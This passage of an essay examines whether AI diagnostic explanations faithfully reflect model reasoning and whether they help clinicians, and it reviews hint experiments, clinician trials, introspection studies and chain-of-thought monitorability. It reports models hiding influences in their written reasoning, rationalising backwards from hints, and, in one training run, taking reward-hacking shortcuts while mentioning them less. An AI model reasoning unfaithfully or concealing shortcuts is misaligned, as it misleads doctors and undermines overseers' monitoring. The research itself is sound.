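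Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. Claude chose the hinted answer about as often when it mentioned the hint as when it didn't, so mentioning the hint would have helped a reader but did not make its answers more accurate. When the hint was correct, Claude never mentioned it.

The search may have missed subtle mentions, and the models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers. Someone who tells a model that the answer is B may also seem to want an argument for B. A less direct cue, making B the correct answer in every worked example, had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of the questions that followed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that older models were much easier to sway this way.

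Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of misleading statement on 8,627 questions. One gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the evidence and 49% of the time after the assertion. Two models with downloadable weights were easier to mislead, but they also followed the assertion more often than the evidence. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by 4.

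For 1,153 of the questions, the researchers also checked whether the models mentioned the planted line. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so they could check only the answers users see from that model. The full reasoning of the other two models left out the line in 2% to 19% of cases. The visible answers of all three left it out 73% to 93% of the time when it was a bare assertion, and 10% to 54% of the time when it was fabricated evidence.

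A doctor using a commercial system therefore probably gets the less informative of the two texts. To estimate how much difference this makes, Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for answers that the planted line had swayed. With false alarms at 5%, it caught 78% of them from the full reasoning of the larger downloadable model, but at most 32% from any model's visible answers. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers told it to look for signs they had found in the same data. Without that help, it caught 46% from the full reasoning and at most 18% from the visible answers.

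### Four conditions for faithfulness

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should accept written reasoning as an explanation of a model's output without further checks. They set four conditions for it to be faithful:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the conclusion. If replacing "the ankles aren't swollen" with its opposite leaves the ranking as it was, that step fails.
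- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else, such as the referring doctor's opinion.
- Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the conclusion, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or clinical guidelines.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't fit well with the others. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model may itself reason badly. A faithful report of bad reasoning would be unsound, and a developer looking for faults would want that report, so soundness belongs with justification. The other three conditions are useful for sorting the evidence. The hint experiments mostly reveal failures of completeness, while removing findings or steps tests causal relevance.

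To see how much other researchers rely on written reasoning, they also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025, and checked the medical ones by hand. In 217 papers, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of what the model did. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

One objection is that this standard is too strict, because people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. The first reply is weaker in a hospital, where a doctor can check a model's claims against the same chart used to check a person's. But the doctor can only confirm from the chart that the patient took a flight, not whether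 the flight affected the model's ranking of diagnoses.

Barez and colleagues partly accept another objection, that on hard problems a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, which makes its reasoning part of the computation. This is a good reason not to generalise from exam questions to difficult patients. The same model might rely on its written reasoning to diagnose a rare disease but write reasoning that plays no part in diagnosing a common one, so they want researchers to test each kind of task separately. They would keep using written reasoning for communication and for monitoring models.

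### Influence without a mention

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of this argument. They say hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short text has to leave out some of what a network computes, and a hint may still affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it.

They tested this by swapping texts. In the case of the 67-year-old, a researcher would collect the model's reasoning with and without the line about the referring doctor, and then combine each text with each version of the chart. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for a clot:

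- original chart, original reasoning: 0.10
- chart with the line, original reasoning: 0.25
- original chart, reasoning written after reading the line: 0.60

The line's direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. Its effect through the reasoning is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, even if that reasoning never mentions the referring doctor. For example, the line might lead the model to write at length about the flight and leave out the crackles.

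Zaman and Srivastava found that a professor's opinion, given as a hint, clearly affected three small models' answers to general-knowledge questions through their reasoning, although the reasoning didn't mention it. Results for two larger models were more mixed. The researchers also had models explain the same answer repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting. The language model used to detect mentions found only 31% of them, but the researchers' comparisons with other tests held when they excluded every text containing words from the hint.

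Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar with medical questions. They took 40 texts in which a small reasoning model had adopted the planted answer without mentioning the line. They cut each text off at various points, attached the first part to the original question and let the model finish. The planted answer reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through the typical text with fabricated evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through with a bare assertion. They chose texts in which the line had a strong effect, so the experiment shows that a line the model never mentions can affect its answer through the reasoning, but not how often this happens.

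Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning can help produce an answer even if it doesn't mention a hint, but this is of limited help to a doctor. If the reasoning stresses the flight because a colleague suspected a clot, it meets the condition of causal relevance, yet the doctor still mistakes the colleague's repeated opinion for an independent one. A doctor also reads only one explanation, rather than 16. The point matters more to developers, who can monitor reasoning that carries an influence even when it doesn't name the source.

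### An experiment on real charts

All of the medical experiments used exam-style questions or short questions about single images, and most of the models are now old. A more decisive experiment would use current models and recent, unpublished hospital charts with confirmed diagnoses, so that no model could have memorised the answers. It could go as follows:

1. The model's developer gives the researchers the full reasoning as well as the visible explanation.
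2. Clinicians who haven't seen the model's output mark facts in each chart whose alteration should change the ranking, and others whose alteration shouldn't. For the 67-year-old, a newly swollen calf should raise the probability of a clot, while a different occupation probably shouldn't.
3. The researchers run every version many times, including the unaltered chart, and record the probability of each disease instead of only the top choice.
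4. They compare findings that the explanation cites with findings that it doesn't cite but that clinicians consider equally important. If the explanation is faithful, altering the cited ones should move the probabilities more.
5. They plant the kinds of error that real charts contain, such as a mistaken diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note, or another patient's blood result. Whenever an error moves the ranking, they check whether each text mentions it.
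6. They swap reasoning between the altered and unaltered charts, to measure how much of each effect passes through the text.

If altering the cited findings changed the ranking no more than altering the uncited ones, doctors should treat the explanation as a justification at most. If altering the cited findings changed it more, and the model nearly always disclosed an error that had influenced it, doctors would have good reason to consider its explanations faithful in that kind of case. If the model disclosed the error in all of 300 charts where one had changed the ranking, the true rate of nondisclosure in such charts would be below about 1%. A hospital could run most of these tests on its own records, but it would need the developer's help to read the full reasoning or swap it between charts.

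## Do explanations help clinicians judge the AI?

Even if the model's explanation for the 67-year-old passes every test of faithfulness, it helps the patient only if the doctor uses it to accept the model's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

Average accuracy can hide both. In this invented example, a system classifies each of 100 patients as having pneumonia or not, and it is right about 80 of them. One group of doctors sees only the system's answer, and the other also sees an explanation. The figures show how many patients each group diagnoses correctly.

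| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right (80 patients) | 64 | 76 |
| System wrong (20 patients) | 16 | 4 |
| All 100 patients | 80 | 80 |

Explanations led doctors to follow the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Under-reliance fell from 16 patients to 4, while over-reliance rose from 4 patients to 16. Because the total did not change, a study that reported only the total would appear to show that explanations make no difference.

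The total also depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose it is right for a share *p* of patients, and doctors are right in a share *a* of those cases and a share *b* of the rest. Their overall accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

In this example, doctors who see explanations are right 95% of the time when the system is right (*a*) and 20% of the time when it is wrong (*b*). If the system is right 95% of the time, these doctors are right about 91% of the time. At a hospital where the system relies on a misleading shortcut and is right only 60% of the time, they are right 65% of the time. Doctors without explanations are right 80% of the time in both cases. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore make explanations look helpful even if they would do harm elsewhere.

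### Heatmaps from a biased model

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases much like the 67-year-old's, each with a history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing trouble.

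Each participant assessed two cases without help and six with a model's predictions. About half also saw image-based explanations of those predictions. For three of the six cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Accuracy without help was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from it in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
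| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, 7.2 points, is less than two thirds of the loss. Bihorac (2026), a physician who teaches AI in medicine, also concludes in the essay *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that showing clinicians the areas the model had used did little to help.

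This fits what Chapagai and colleagues found in a study without human readers: heatmaps barely distinguish a network's mistakes from its correct findings, so they give clinicians little help in spotting the mistakes.

### Marks that a reader can check

When an AI explains its diagnosis by outlining a suspected bleed, the doctor can look inside the outline and see whether there is blood. A heatmap doesn't allow this check because it describes the model, which the doctor can't inspect.

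*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested such marks on CT scans of the head. 125 readers from ten countries decided whether each of 50 patients had bleeding inside the skull. Each reader saw every scan in three separate sessions: alone, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus marks on the scan. The marks reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, mainly on difficult scans that did show a bleed.

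The Lancet Digital Health published the trial in 2026, and Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) gives more of its numbers. Fifty of the readers were radiologists, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 1.84, compared with reading alone. For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. Some of this gain comes from the advice rather than the annotations, because the comparison is with reading without AI.

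Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. But right advice was four times as common as wrong advice in this trial, so readers had many more chances to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. With a less accurate system, over-reliance could do more harm than under-reliance.

Radiologists also did better with explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which they looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% with an explainable system and 79.1% with a black box. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain presumably came from fewer false alarms. A radiologist who can see which spot the system flagged can dismiss it if it is a rib or a blood vessel.

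In a 2024 experiment in Radiology, Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation: marks on the image and similar images from earlier cases. Physicians reading chest X-rays were more accurate with the marks than with the similar images when the AI's advice was right, but not when it was wrong.

When an AI explains a diagnosis by marking part of an image, the doctor can check only the part it marked. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about systems that judge how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch errors in them, but it didn't show how the system had got from the lesions to the stage. They trusted another type most, because it resembled their own clinical reasoning. For the 67-year-old, an outline around the shadow would help the doctor confirm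 that the shadow exists, but the hard part is deciding whether pneumonia, heart failure or a clot caused it.

### Gains that vary from reader to reader

Models with built-in explanations have rarely been tested with clinicians. Barnett and colleagues built an EEG model that matches a patient's recording with earlier examples, and found that clinicians classified recordings better with the model than without it. This shows that the model is useful, but not that the examples helped, because nobody in the comparison received the same answers without the examples.

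In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues adapted a prototype model to estimate the age of a fetus from images. They found that clinicians varied in how much they trusted and relied on the model, and in how much it improved their performance.

Dermatologists also vary in how much explanations help them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues gave 76 dermatologists a system's predictions for skin lesions, with and without explanations. Average balanced accuracy was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of those changes must be due to chance, since anyone's score varies a little between sets of images. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume from the average improvement that explanations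 would help each of its doctors.

### Arguments from a language model

A language model gives the doctor reasons along with its answer, but early results were discouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 physicians access to GPT-4 for up to six written cases, while another 25 used only conventional resources such as reference websites. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

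The physicians therefore seem to have left a lot of good advice unused. But the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians had to write their own, so better instructions may explain part of the gap. The trial ran in late 2023, and both the models and doctors' familiarity with them have changed since.

A newer trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2026, tested over-reliance directly. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Bihorac reports that this group averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the group whose suggestions were all accurate.

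The 11.6-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gap averaged about 23 points on those three. It was probably even larger for physicians who read the flawed advice, because consulting the model was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

One of the planted errors shows how an explanation might have helped. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerves fail to activate muscles properly. The AI instead suggested ALS, citing an electrical muscle test result that the physicians had never received. Anyone who compared the explanation with the chart could have caught the mistake, but a doctor in a hurry may see a specific test result as a reason to trust the conclusion.

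The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also can't separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of the explanation for it. Researchers have to vary the explanation to do that.

### The format of the argument

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The other three groups each received advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

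The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 points above those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's mistakes.

Their own figures give a less flattering picture. These are the percentages of cases in which radiologists gave GPT-4's first diagnosis as their own.

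| | Little or no explanation | List of five | Step-by-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6 | 80.0 | 30.4 |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. A simpler reason for their higher accuracy is that GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The question remains open, though, because the reasoning still showed an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy.

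The list of five is more worrying, because it resembles a proper differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so readers stop considering diseases that aren't on it. That may be right, but GPT-4 also put the wrong disease first in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote lists, compared with only four when it wrote steps. The extra mistakes may have been more believable. A fair test would show the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

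### Expertise and a first opinion

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied only the explanation that came with the AI's advice. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a paragraph by GPT-4V, an early model that could read images. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points.

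| | Answer only | Heatmap | Similar images | Paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

The results follow the same pattern as the invented example. Compared with the answer alone, the paragraph raised scores by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 when it was wrong. On average, the paragraph still helped by about 2.9 points, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

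The team also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph alone. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article, Xu suggests this is because clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas other people use it to form their opinion.

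That's plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate. The physicians gained least from the paragraphs, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the bare answer, although that difference could be due to chance.

If doctors resist bad advice by comparing it with their own opinion, they need to form that opinion before they see the advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues also varied whether physicians gave a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's output. When physicians saw the AI's answer and a paragraph first, the share who were right only in cases where the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy didn't depend on the order, though.

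Other trials of whether the AI or the physician should go first have found no clear effect on accuracy either. In one by Everett and colleagues, described by Bihorac, 70 physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order did affect the AI's answers. When the AI had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges analysed, compared with 3% when it went first. The doctor treating the 67-year-old might therefore mistake a repetition of their own diagnoses for an independent second opinion.

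In another experiment that Bihorac cites, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an AI that gradually became less reliable. Writing down their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

### Trust, satisfaction and time

Explanations increase trust more consistently than they improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), Chanda and colleagues found that explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Accuracy also rose, but not significantly. Greater confidence helps patients only if clinicians gain it mainly when their diagnoses are correct.

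Explanations don't always increase clinicians' trust in AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations significantly increased trust in four of seven imaging studies and had little or no effect in two. The remaining study was inconclusive.

Clinicians can care more about whether an AI system explains itself than about how accurate it is. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals rated 16 imaginary AI systems. Whether a system explained itself affected their trust about six times as much as its stated accuracy did. A familiar interface mattered slightly more than explanations. The preference for explanations over accuracy goes back to the first medical AI systems. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam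 and Mueller, 2021) describes an early survey by Teach and Shortliffe in which physicians most wanted a diagnostic system to explain its decisions and ranked avoiding wrong diagnoses among the least important features.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and accuracy. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung lesions with a conversational AI that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with highlighted passages. They trusted the highlighted text most (4.17 on a five-point scale) and the table least (3.02), but their accuracy was nearly the same with both, at 96.4% for the text and 96.8% for the table. The experiment could have missed a real difference in accuracy, because the cases offered only three possible answers and nearly everyone got them right. Still, it shows that a large difference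 in trust can occur without a large difference in accuracy.

The practitioners also took about 14 seconds longer per case when the AI made more mistakes, and their accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%. They may have spent the extra time checking. They also had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before seeing the AI's advice. A doctor with a full emergency department may not have time for either. Explanations don't necessarily save time. In the trial by Gaube and colleagues, even correct annotated advice didn't significantly reduce the time taken to read head scans.

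For patients, satisfaction has some value of its own. Alam and Mueller had 80 students play patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated AI over six imaginary weeks. The AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely explanation, and changed this to coeliac disease when the patient didn't improve. Giving reasons for each decision raised satisfaction mainly while the diagnosis was in doubt. A general introduction to how the AI worked didn't make the students less disappointed, but it helped them understand why the diagnosis had changed.

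Doctors and patients may want different kinds of explanation. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals. The 67-year-old might prefer to hear that pneumonia would have been unlikely without the shadow. Satisfaction scores don't measure whether such an answer would help a patient notice an error in the record.

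### A trial in real care

Nearly all of these experiments used stored images or written cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answer. Researchers also chose how often the AI was wrong, and sometimes what kind of mistakes it made. A trial in ordinary care, using the mistakes a system makes on its own, would avoid both problems. It could compare usual care, the system alone, and the system with explanations, the three groups needed to judge whether testing is enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, recommends also testing explanations that come with a measure of uncertainty, and recording each time a clinician overrides the system.

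For patients like the 67-year-old, hospitals could randomly assign whole shifts of doctors to these four groups. Assigning individual patients would be simpler, but a doctor who had learned from yesterday's explanations would use that knowledge on a patient assigned no explanation. The doctors would record a diagnosis before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Specialists who didn't know the system's advice would later establish the true diagnosis from tests and follow-up. The researchers could then count how often doctors had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, or the reverse, and check whether patients got the right treatment sooner and suffered less harm.

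Such a trial would have to be large, because it would depend on the cases in which the system was wrong. Suppose the system is wrong about one patient in ten, and doctors follow 60% of its wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, the researchers would need about 385 wrong results, and therefore about 3,850 patients, in each group. They would need more because patients with the same doctor get similar treatment.

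Hospitals would have a good reason to demand explanations if they led doctors to reject more of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, and if patients did better. If doctors instead followed more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, the explanations would mostly be persuading them, and whether patients benefited would depend on how often the AI was right.

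## Does moving to general AI make explanation easier or harder?

By the time the results of a trial that size come out, the developer may well have replaced the system with a more general one. The hospital would then need to know whether the new system is easier or harder to explain.

Diagnostic AI has already moved part of the way toward general AI. CheXNet was built to detect disease in one kind of image. MAIRA-2 writes a report on a chest X-ray, and MedGemma answers questions about several kinds of medical image. The language models inside Dr. CaBot and MAI-DxO can also write software or translate a letter. None of these systems does everything a doctor does, since they mostly work from records that someone else made.

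Some people expect general AI to make explanation easier, because users can discuss a general model's answers with it. Others expect explanation to get harder, because more happens inside the model and training can change what it discloses. A third view is that a general system can answer a wider range of questions, but making those answers faithful remains a separate engineering problem.

### The same questions for both systems

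The doctor treating the 67-year-old wants to know why the system didn't suggest a clot, and what finding would change its answer.

CheXNet can't help diagnose a clot because it doesn't score clots or receive information about the patient's flight or legs. A doctor in a hurry could mistake its output for evidence against a clot.

It is easier to find out what would change CheXNet's answer, but somebody has to run an experiment. Removing the shadow, for example, shows how much the network's score for that film depends on the shadow. The same test won't work for a swollen calf, because the network has no way of taking one into account.

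A language model can answer both questions at once, even if nobody anticipated them. It might reply that a clot is less likely because the legs look normal and the crackles fit an infection, but that a swollen calf would make a clot the most likely diagnosis. It can also adapt its answer to the patient. This flexibility is the best reason to expect general AI to make explanation easier.

However, the remark about the calf is only a prediction of what the model would do. The doctor can check it by adding a swollen calf to the record and asking for a new ranking, preferably in a new conversation, because in the old one the prediction could lead the model to rank the clot first. If the clot doesn't move to the top, the reply was medically sensible but wrong about what the model would do.

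### Explanations as forecasts

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of check on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model read a short description of a patient, predicted whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The researchers then picked another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. A second model, the observer, guessed what the first would predict for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the score is

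(*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

For example, if explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the observer's errors, so the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%.

Across 7,000 such pairs, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Three of the seven datasets were medical, and the others covered subjects such as income and moral dilemmas. So the explanations contained information about how the models decide, though even the best left about two thirds of the errors. The patient cases were also much simpler than the 67-year-old's, with about ten features each and a yes-or-no answer.

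In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation made things worse by leading all five observer models to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Scores rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The share of highly misleading explanations was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.8% for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size matters little once a model is moderately capable.

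Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers. These explanations helped the observer less than the model's own, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

### What a model can report about itself

An earlier result suggests that this self-knowledge has large gaps. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues recount that some of these features worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model didn't mention the lookup table and instead described the method taught in schools, adding the digits in columns and carrying the one.

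In another case, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented the steps as if they had led forwards to 4. A diagnostic model could do the same if the referring doctor had written "probably pneumonia".

To find out whether models can ever report their internal states, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put known concepts into Claude's activity. The method starts by recording the internal numbers *h* while the model reads text in capital letters, and again while it reads a control text. The difference, *v*, stands for "all capitals". The researcher then adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation:

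*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Lindsey added a concept to Claude Opus 4.1's internal activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported one that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, and with the best settings they succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the details they add.

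Another experiment is closer to what a doctor needs. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity, as a faithful explanation should.

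In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model may detect only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic, without altering its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Claude's results, often reported this prompt as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The experiment shows a weakness in the method, but it doesn't establish that Claude lacks the ability, because the researchers couldn't test Lindsey's own models this way.

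Later results also point both ways. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports evidence that models process information about their internal state, and regulate whether to report it, before they answer. But in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it where the answer formed. The model could learn to name this state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched control runs, with one exception, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

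None of these experiments tested whether a model could report which finding had influenced a diagnosis. A model might detect a foreign concept in its internal activity and still be unable to report how much a patient's fever influenced its diagnosis.

### Larger models and their written steps

Early work suggested that written reasoning would become less faithful as models grew. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and found that on many tasks larger models' answers depended on it less. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted answers in the prompt. When the models used these answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

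Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found the opposite trend on a task where every step has one right answer. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes out the arrangement after each one. Suppose the model correctly writes B, A, C, D, the researcher changes this to C, A, B, D, and the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the written arrangement will continue with C, A, D, B, while one that kept track internally will write B, A, D, C.

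The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the answer that followed from the altered text 16% to 18% of the time, while the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97% to 100% of the time. Part of this difference arose because small models lost track of the letters altogether, but among reasonably capable models the rate still rose with size when Xin counted only problems they had tracked correctly before the change.

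These results are compatible because larger models follow their written steps more closely when they need them, but need them for fewer tasks. No model Xin tested could handle four or more swaps without writing them down, so a capable model had to rely on its text. With only two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest. A leading model may already be able to diagnose a typical case of pneumonia without writing anything, but may still need written steps for a patient with three interacting diseases.

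Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training on text and some design changes improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but they expect the need for written steps to keep shrinking and conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

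A model's training may matter more than its size. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. According to Xin, a model's family and training method predicted whether it acknowledged a hint better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found that size didn't predict faithfulness, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning was the best predictor in its sample. But the models whose answers depended most on their reasoning were also easier for a user to sway, which would be a drawback if the referring doctor were wrong.

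On Xin's swapping task, by contrast, further training made almost no difference in models with at least 4 billion parameters. Xin measured whether the answer depends on the text, while Young measured whether the text mentions an influence, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### When training penalises the text

Training can also change what a model reports about how it did a task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by no longer mentioning them.

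According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google didn't use the run for any production model.

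A hospital could make the same mistake with good intentions. If it penalised a model for citing a patient's postcode, the model might stop citing the postcode but keep using it. Rewarding reasoning that physicians find convincing could have a similar effect, because training would favour that reasoning whether or not it produced the diagnosis.

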